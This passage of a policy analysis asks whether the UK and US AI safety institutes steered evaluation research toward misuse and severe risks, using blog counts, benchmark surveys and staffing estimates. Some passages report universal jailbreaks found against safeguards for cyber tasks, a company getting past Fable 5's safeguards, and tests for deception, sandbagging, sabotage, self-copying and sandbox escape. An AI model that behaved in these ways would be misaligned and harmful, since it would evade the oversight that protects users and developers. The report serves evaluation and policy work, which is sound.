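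The problem of measuring everyday harm has outlasted these early criticisms. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute still listed effects on society among the things that the public sector found difficult to measure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). That shows a continuing gap, but the gap could exist because the work is hard and not because governments paid for something else. The British state also paid for some of the criticism. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Evaluation of foundation models*, public research money supported the project that produced *Under the radar?*

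### The case for specialising

Araujo and colleagues reply that the institutes deliberately left out other problems. A health or finance regulator is better placed to judge AI in its own sector, while the most advanced models change so quickly that governments benefit from a dedicated body to follow them. They suggest that the institutes answer the critics by publishing their priorities and explaining why they ranked them that way.

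This argument is strongest for weapons and cyber-attacks, where testers need secret knowledge and close ties to the security services, while a university can study bias without either.

There is some evidence that outside evaluators assess AI's social impacts well. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other subjects from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly). Outside evaluators averaged 2.64 and developers 0.77. The comparison favors outside evaluators because the researchers searched for outside studies of these subjects but included developers' reports whether or not they covered them. Still, the outside scores show that detailed independent work exists.

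Specialisation is harder to defend where only developers have the relevant information, such as how much energy they used to train a model or what they paid the people who labelled its data. An institute with good access to developers could have asked for these figures.

Defenders can also point out that work on misuse produces methods that are useful for other subjects. Inspect and HiBayES, for example, can also be used to test for bias. AISI also funds alignment research and studies how AI influences people, so its programme covers more than misuse.

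### What AISI has published and funded

The table sorts the 97 posts that AISI listed on its blog from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Misuse includes cyber defence, data poisoning and safeguards against misuse. Control and alignment includes tests of whether models sabotage work, cheat, copy themselves or escape from a sandbox. Posts on general methods or several risks have their own row. The last row contains progress reports, general plans, and news of partnerships, funding, staff and events. Undated posts take the year of the posts listed around them.

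| Main subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 8 | 13 | 22 |
| Control and alignment | 1 | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| General methods, or several risks | 11 | 9 | 6 | 26 |
| Announcements and plans | 9 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

Misuse accounts for 22 of the 74 posts that are not announcements, or 30%. Its share rose from 30% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, a difference of only a few posts. Another reader might classify some posts differently. For example, the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is listed under "several risks", although much of it concerned misuse. But misuse would become a majority only if 16 of the 26 posts in that row were reclassified as misuse.

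The grants suggest even less focus on misuse, since 60 of the 80 awards announced on the blog went to alignment and the other 20 to making society more resilient. This count excludes awards from the Challenge Fund, which also pays for work on safeguards, because the blog doesn't list them.

The published record probably understates AISI's work on misuse, because AISI has most reason to withhold tests that involve weapons. Counting publications also doesn't measure effort, since a blog post can represent a week's work or a year's. AISI puts cyber, chemical and biological misuse first when it describes its evaluations, so misuse may well take up more than 30% of its researchers' time. CAISI has published too little for a similar count to be useful, especially since the restrictions of June 2026.

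The critics have a stronger case if "misuse" is replaced with "severe risks". Of the 48 posts about a single kind of risk, 40 concern misuse or control and only eight concern other effects on people and society. The division is imperfect, since three of the misuse posts deal with fraud, other crime and child sexual abuse images, which already harm ordinary people. But none of the posts has bias, environmental costs or the treatment of data workers as its main subject. AISI's founding mission was wide enough to include more of these subjects. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted it to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI, without limiting this to attacks or loss of control.

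### Did the wider field follow?

When the institutes began, most tests of AI safety and ethics covered representation and bias in text rather than misuse, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's analysis of a December 2023 collection of such tests. This complicates the argument that measurable subjects crowd out bias. The better criticism is that these tests covered the parts of bias that are easiest to score.

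There is direct evidence that governments influenced what evaluators did. One of the institute's interviewees said that clients had begun to ask for red-teaming because "that's what the regulators seem to care about". A team of academics also based a set of red-teaming questions on the 2023 US executive order. But testers can use red-teaming to look for misinformation or bias as well as to check whether a model helps with weapons. These examples therefore show that government attention made the method more popular, but not that research on misuse grew at the expense of other subjects.

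In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six general benchmarks, five of them commonly used by large developers, according to the risks in the EU's code of practice. They prepared a sample of 597 questions labelled by people to check the model's judgement. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. The remaining 7% or so covered other risks, including weapons, cyber-attacks and bias. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research autonomously.

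These benchmarks contain less on misuse than we would expect if government demand had turned the whole field towards it, but they are weak evidence about recent changes. One general-knowledge test, published before the institutes existed, supplies 59% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues also left out specialised tests such as SecureBio's, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to assess biological risks. Their results show that widely used general tests hardly cover severe risks, but coverage may have grown in specialised tests.

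Research papers give a better picture of change over time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. This fits part of the critics' account, but alignment research mostly concerns what a model might do by itself, not how people might misuse it. Such behavior is usually harder to measure than whether a model can answer a question about a virus.

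Strauss and colleagues also looked for papers on what happens once people use AI, in areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These made up only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. They counted 53 university papers and eight company papers on misinformation, after dividing the credit for joint papers. They blame commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk for the companies' choices. But universities have no AI products to protect and their share was only slightly higher, so their lack of data on real use is probably also part of the explanation.

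Others think there is still too little work on misuse. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls for more specific tests of help with weapons, cyber-attacks and military uses of AI. It also warns that benchmarks can become policy without anyone deciding that they should, and this applies to every subject here. A regulator may start using a test because it is available and end up treating the score as a definition of safety.

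None of these studies measures misuse's share of safety research as a whole before and after the institutes began, so we don't know whether that share rose. Misuse has probably become a bigger focus of specialised evaluations, though, because governments hired people and awarded contracts to test for it.

### The companies had chosen similar risks

Developers' safety policies show a similar focus. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The companies tended to concentrate on risks they had listed in advance, such as cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most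 scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks nobody had yet identified.

Anthropic and Google also define weapons risks much as NIST does, largely by whether a model would help someone without expert knowledge, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). OpenAI uses several levels, from a model that makes public information easier to access to one that plans and carries out a whole attack.

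The timing makes it hard to credit or blame the institutes for this list of risks. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before either institute existed, though the British taskforce already did. OpenAI published a draft of its own that December. US AISI later cited both in its guidance on misuse, so the companies had at least some influence on the government.

Governments did help the approach spread. Seven companies shared their safety policies at the 2023 summit, as Araujo and colleagues note, and the twelve frameworks followed the next summit. A company without such a policy now had a reason to write one and several examples to copy. The institutes and the companies also drew on the same small group of researchers, many of whom already worried about catastrophic risks. This shared background may be a better explanation than pressure from either side for why they chose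 the same subjects.

### Has other research shrunk?

The clearest decline is in what developers report about their own models. Reuel and colleagues examined the reports that accompanied 186 models and published average scores for each quarter. Combining the quarters, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly averages on their scale from 0 to 3:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs |
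|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Some of this could reflect a change in which companies released models, but individual companies also reported less. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models and only vague statements for its most recent release.

The timing of the declines in reporting doesn't fit well with the institutes having caused them. Reuel and colleagues date the significant fall in reporting on environmental costs from late 2023, when the institutes began, but their average score had already dropped from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.63 in the first three quarters of 2023. The average score for bias fell later, from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second. US AISI signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, but they covered only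 two of the many developers in these averages. The British and American governments turned away from bias and fairness only in early 2025, after that fall. By the third quarter of 2025 the score for bias had recovered to 1.09, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, who gave commercial and political reasons for the gaps. One said companies often run such evaluations only if the results help sell the product or affect the business directly, or "if regulation forces us". Another explanation was that environmental costs had become a "touchy subject". An interviewee said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

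That last answer does implicate governments, but not in the way the charge suggests. A company that plays down bias because politicians dislike the subject has lost a reason to study it. Its problem isn't that its researchers are all busy testing for biological weapons. The remark about regulation also suggests that governments could have created demand for research on bias if they had wanted to, as they did for research on misuse.

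A less detailed report also does not necessarily mean less research. Developers may test for bias and keep the results private, and outside evaluators continued to publish detailed work on bias. The best-documented case of government ending work on bias is its removal from AISI's own remit. Ministers made that decision openly, and it did not depend on other research crowding out work on bias.

Research that never began is much harder to find because it leaves no papers to count. Someone could survey researchers who took the institutes' jobs, grants or contracts about what they would otherwise have worked on, but nobody appears to have published such a survey. For now, the evidence supports only the claim about the institutes' own work, and "severe risks" describes their focus more accurately than "misuse" does.

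## How much of this growth would have happened without the institutes?

Much of this growth would probably have happened without the institutes. Private testers had examined unreleased models before either institute existed, and researchers were already publishing safety benchmarks at a record rate. The institutes clearly added free software and tests that depend on state secrets. Their effect on the number of people who do evaluations is harder to estimate, because it depends on what their staff would otherwise have done.

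### What was under way before November 2023

ARC Evals, the group now called METR, was the furthest ahead. Its report on testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023), is dated 17 March 2023, a month before the British government announced funding for its taskforce. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, to examine whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. They gave four simple agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest.

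Other groups were also turning to evaluations in 2023. In May, a team led by Google DeepMind, with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and involve outside evaluators. Apollo Research launched the same month, and Anthropic published its first safety policy in September. In November, days after the Bletchley summit, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, a call it had almost certainly planned before the institutes opened.

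The main ideas, a few specialist organisations and some private money were in place before the institutes, but the field was tiny. The ARC Evals paper has 13 authors, while AISI alone had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

### What the growth figures show

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of research on evaluating frontier models. The available figures cover related subjects, and each has a weakness.

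| What the figures count | Trend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at five leading AI conferences | 1,206 in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024 | Covers all AI research |
| New AI safety benchmarks | About 14 in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 47 in 2024 | Leaves out secret tests |
| Studies of safety cases for AI | Slow growth from 2021 to 2023, then a sharp rise | Doesn't show what prompted the work |
| Technical AI safety staff | About 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 | The second count includes more organisations |

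The conference figures, from *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), work out to growth of about 26% a year. Any count of evaluation papers would probably have risen over the same decade because AI research grew. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that publications on AI safety had been increasing since 2016, seven years before the institutes existed.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and reports that the number of new ones rose by 307% in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell faster in 2025. Solanke connects the surge to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The institutes can't have caused it, since they opened in the last two months of that year and a benchmark usually takes months to make.

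The later decline doesn't show that the institutes had no effect. AISI keeps many of its tests secret, and a catalogue may miss the newest benchmarks. A cyber range that takes five months to build also counts as one benchmark, the same as a short list of questions. The 2024 total of 47 new safety benchmarks was still high, compared with about 22 if they had grown only as fast as AI research in general.

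Such totals depend heavily on definitions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks, using a definition that includes fairness and privacy, and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they were meant to uncover. In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of the 195 benchmarks had stale code repositories. By 2024 the field may have needed better maintenance of existing benchmarks more than new ones, and a count of new releases excludes any maintenance AISI paid for.

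Safety cases show a different pattern. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that research on safety cases increased sharply from 2024. The timing is consistent with AISI's influence, and its staff helped write many of the early papers. But Clymer and colleagues published their paper on safety cases before AISI announced its programme, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

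The staffing figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that there were 604 technical safety staff in 2025. A forecast based on the author's 2022 data, from before the institutes, predicted 484. The new dataset includes organisations that the old one left out, so the difference of 120 may not reflect the institutes' effect. It is close to the size of AISI's technical team, but this is probably a coincidence.

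The dataset also cannot show whether growth sped up in 2023, because it lists every organisation with its present number of staff for each year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who was in the field in 2015 thought the figure of about 50 people for that year was too high and would have guessed 30 at most.

### How many of the staff were additional?

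Suppose the institutes hire 100 people, and a share *q* of them would otherwise have done evaluation work somewhere else. The net gain for evaluation is:

net gain = 100(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.3, the field gains 70 people. If it is 0.7, the field gains 30.

Some of those 70 or 30 people might otherwise have done other safety research, such as alignment or interpretability. If a share *r* of the hires would have done so, AI safety as a whole gains only 100(1 − *q* − *r*) people.

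| *q* | *r* | Gain for evaluation | Loss for other safety research | Gain for safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

In the second case, evaluation gains 70 people but safety research as a whole gains only 10. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a year of evaluation work is worth compared with a year of alignment research.

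The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every job an institute's recruit would have taken stays unfilled. If METR loses a candidate to AISI, it can hire someone else. With *q* at 0.7, 70 of 100 recruits would otherwise have taken evaluation jobs elsewhere. If newcomers to the field fill half of those jobs, the net gain rises from 30 to 65.

Staff histories provide examples of each possibility but no reliable estimate. Paul Christiano, who became US AISI's head of AI safety, wrote the ARC Evals paper with 12 co-authors, so he would probably have stayed involved in evaluation. Geoffrey Irving's move from Google DeepMind may have taken some of his time away from alignment research, although he has since led such research at AISI. JJ Allaire came from statistical software and might never have worked on AI safety without AISI.

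The institute staff whose previous employers are known are too few and too prominent to represent the rest. A full list of previous employers would help, but it wouldn't show what those people would have done without the institutes. An engineer who left a software company for AISI in 2024 might otherwise have joined METR or Anthropic a year later. In that case, AISI added one year of evaluation work.

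The value of *q* has probably risen over time. In 2023, someone who wanted to test frontier models had very few employers to choose from. By 2026, developers had larger testing teams, private evaluators were growing, and the EU had started to buy evaluations. Without AISI, well over half of its first 30 researchers probably would not have worked on evaluation during what was their first year or two there. That share could be much lower for people it hires now.

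### What would evaluators have used instead of Inspect?

The evidence is better for tools because some adopters had clear alternatives. Apollo would have kept its own framework and spent months adding features that Inspect already had or would soon have. METR would have kept using Vivaria. UK AISI quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations, but METR ran evaluations before Inspect existed.

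The saving in labour was useful but not enormous. If ten organisations each avoided six months of work by one engineer, they would save five years of engineering between them. AISI's technical staff put in that much time in under three weeks. The larger benefit is that organisations can now exchange tests and compare results, which none of them could have achieved by improving its own software.

Someone else would probably have produced a common tool eventually. Harbor, the format that Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses, came out in November 2025, 18 months after Inspect. That suggests a delay of a year or two, though Harbor's developers might have taken longer without Inspect to learn from. An AI company might also have built the substitute, which would have made it less attractive to independent testers and other companies.

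### Could private testers have run the same tests?

Private evaluators could have run many of these evaluations without the institutes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes work by several of them alongside AISI. SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology with the relevant content filters off. The security company Irregular used the model to look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware. The model solved 19 of 197 challenges and also found serious vulnerabilities in widely used systems. Apollo tested it for deception and deliberate underperformance, and METR tested its ability to carry out long software tasks.

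AISI's tests covered more subjects than any of these, including the model's cyber abilities, its willingness to sabotage safety research, how easily people could monitor it, and its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. A private organisation with enough money could have built a similar range.

AISI's most valuable findings were about the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some let the model work through long attacks. OpenAI then worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported.

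AISI could read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for misuse, see how the filters classified each message, and read OpenAI's exact policies. But four private red teams also had the first two kinds of access for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it fixed all of those teams' findings before launch, but it doesn't report how many of AISI's jailbreaks the teams had also found.

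OpenAI could use its records to measure how much AISI added. If AISI reported ten jailbreaks and the private teams had independently found six of them, AISI added four. Others might have found those four later, but this number would still be much better evidence of AISI's contribution than a count of everything it found.

AISI may also have made such access easier for others to get. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most outside evaluators could still only send prompts to a model and read its answers. A small but growing number of projects with government institutes had tried deeper access, including to models' reasoning and companies' internal documents. Seven months later OpenAI gave private red teams access it called "unprecedented". Earlier work with governments may have made OpenAI more comfortable with this, but OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason. ARC Evals had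 also obtained models before release without government help.

Tests that use secret information about weapons, like those of the TRAINS taskforce, are the clearest exception. A private company can hire people with security clearances, but a government must still decide what they may see and where they may run the test. Without CAISI, a weapons laboratory or the NSA could have done this work, so the institutes' unique contribution was probably smaller than that of the government as a whole.

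### The UK and US compared

Britain and the United States look like a natural experiment in whether funding matters. Both opened institutes in November 2023, but Britain's AISI now has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI. The developers' documents that the publication Transformer examined credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities but credited none to CAISI, which suggests that the money made a difference.

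OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 partly supports this. It has four sections on AISI's tests and none on CAISI's. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI carried out additional tests of the model before its public launch in July, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

OpenAI's equivalent document for GPT-5.5, from April, makes the comparison look even less reliable. It had one section on cyber tests by CAISI and another on those by AISI. By July the CAISI section was gone. CAISI's budget hadn't changed, but the administration had stopped its public reports in June. It isn't clear whether this also stopped OpenAI from describing CAISI's work, but the timing makes that a better explanation than a lack of money.

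Counting vulnerabilities also ignores tests that find none. Quartz (2026) reported that before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses and none had found a universal jailbreak. After the US imposed export controls on the models, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This favourable result would be more convincing if CAISI had published it instead of Anthropic, but it still shows that CAISI was doing the same kind of work as AISI.

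Access can distort the comparison in the other direction. AISI couldn't find vulnerabilities in Mythos 5.1 before launch, however large its budget, because Anthropic withheld the model.

Classified results are the biggest unknown. If CAISI found a serious weakness with the NSA's help, it might have told only the developer. AISI also withholds results, but it is freer to let companies describe them. The institutes also had different jobs, since CAISI spent some of its time comparing American and Chinese models.

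CAISI's results also depend partly on AISI's work, because CAISI uses AISI's sandboxing tools. Without AISI, CAISI would have had to build or buy other tools, and the comparison can't show how much that would have slowed it down.

Output also does not seem to rise in proportion to staff. Araujo and colleagues put US AISI's staff at around a dozen in 2024. In its first year or so, this team ran two joint model tests with AISI, drafted detailed guidance on misuse and studied agent hijacking. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a better-funded institute can test more models and publish more about them, but it is little help in estimating how much less evaluation there would be without either institute.

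### Other explanations for the growth

Rising capabilities are the strongest rival explanation for the growth, because a developer that wants to know what its newest model can do keeps needing new tests, whether or not a government asks for them. OpenAI chose 63 harder capture-the-flag challenges after its models had solved nearly all of an earlier set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new ones. OpenAI also replaced outdated tests of whether models can do AI research.

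Companies can also spend on a scale that small institutes can't match. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 family of models. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or 7% of CAISI's annual funding.

Companies' own policies make testing routine. OpenAI organises many of its tests around the "High" and "Critical" risk levels in its own framework, so it would need those tests even if no institute existed. But such policies aren't entirely independent of the institutes, since the AI summits in 2023 and 2024 encouraged more companies to publish them.

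The law has become more important recently. Anthropic (2026) states that its compliance framework includes external evaluators, whose findings contribute to its decisions on "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU's code of practice fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, while company policies cover them only in part. A signatory may therefore have to test for risks that its own policy leaves out. The EU published the code in July 2025, so it can't explain the growth in 2023 and 2024, but it could have created much of the later demand without AISI or CAISI.

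Other parts of government can also create demand for evaluation science. The US imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. That result, which came from a company, perhaps affected policy more than any other test result in 2026. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the result was little evidence that Fable 5 was especially dangerous.

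The controls nevertheless pushed Anthropic to do more evaluation research. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It also promised the government earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. CAISI will benefit from these promises, but the threat to Anthropic's sales made them urgent.

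Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The White House later said that companies didn't need permission to release models. Whether or not they did, Lutnick needed somebody who could run the tests. Without CAISI, the government would still have wanted evaluations, but it would have had fewer people of its own to carry them out.

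### Which channels have the best evidence?

The ranking below is based on how strong the evidence is that each channel led to work that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

| Rank | Channel | Best evidence | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools | Apollo and METR gave up their own software for Inspect | Another shared tool, perhaps a year or two later |
| 2 | Access | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 | Private teams with similar access might have found some of them |
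| 3 | Staff | AISI built a large team when there were few other evaluation jobs | An unknown share of the team would have done similar work elsewhere |
| 4 | Grants and contracts | AISI designed its alignment grants to attract people from other fields | Charities might have paid for some of the same projects |
| 5 | Published results | Outsiders checked and disputed CAISI's scores for DeepSeek | METR, Epoch AI and others publish similar measurements |
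| 6 | Guidance | An international network refers evaluators to a NIST draft | Companies had already written their own policies |

This section starts with tools because two organisations explained what they had used before and why they changed. There is no comparable evidence for staff, so 100 hires could have added 30 people to evaluation science or 70, depending on how many would have worked in it anyway.

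Ranking by size of effect could give a quite different order. Hiring may have mattered more than Inspect, especially in 2023 and 2024, when a few dozen extra people made a large difference to a small field. Secret tests of weapons knowledge may have mattered most, but the public can't see the results or whether a developer changed anything because of them.
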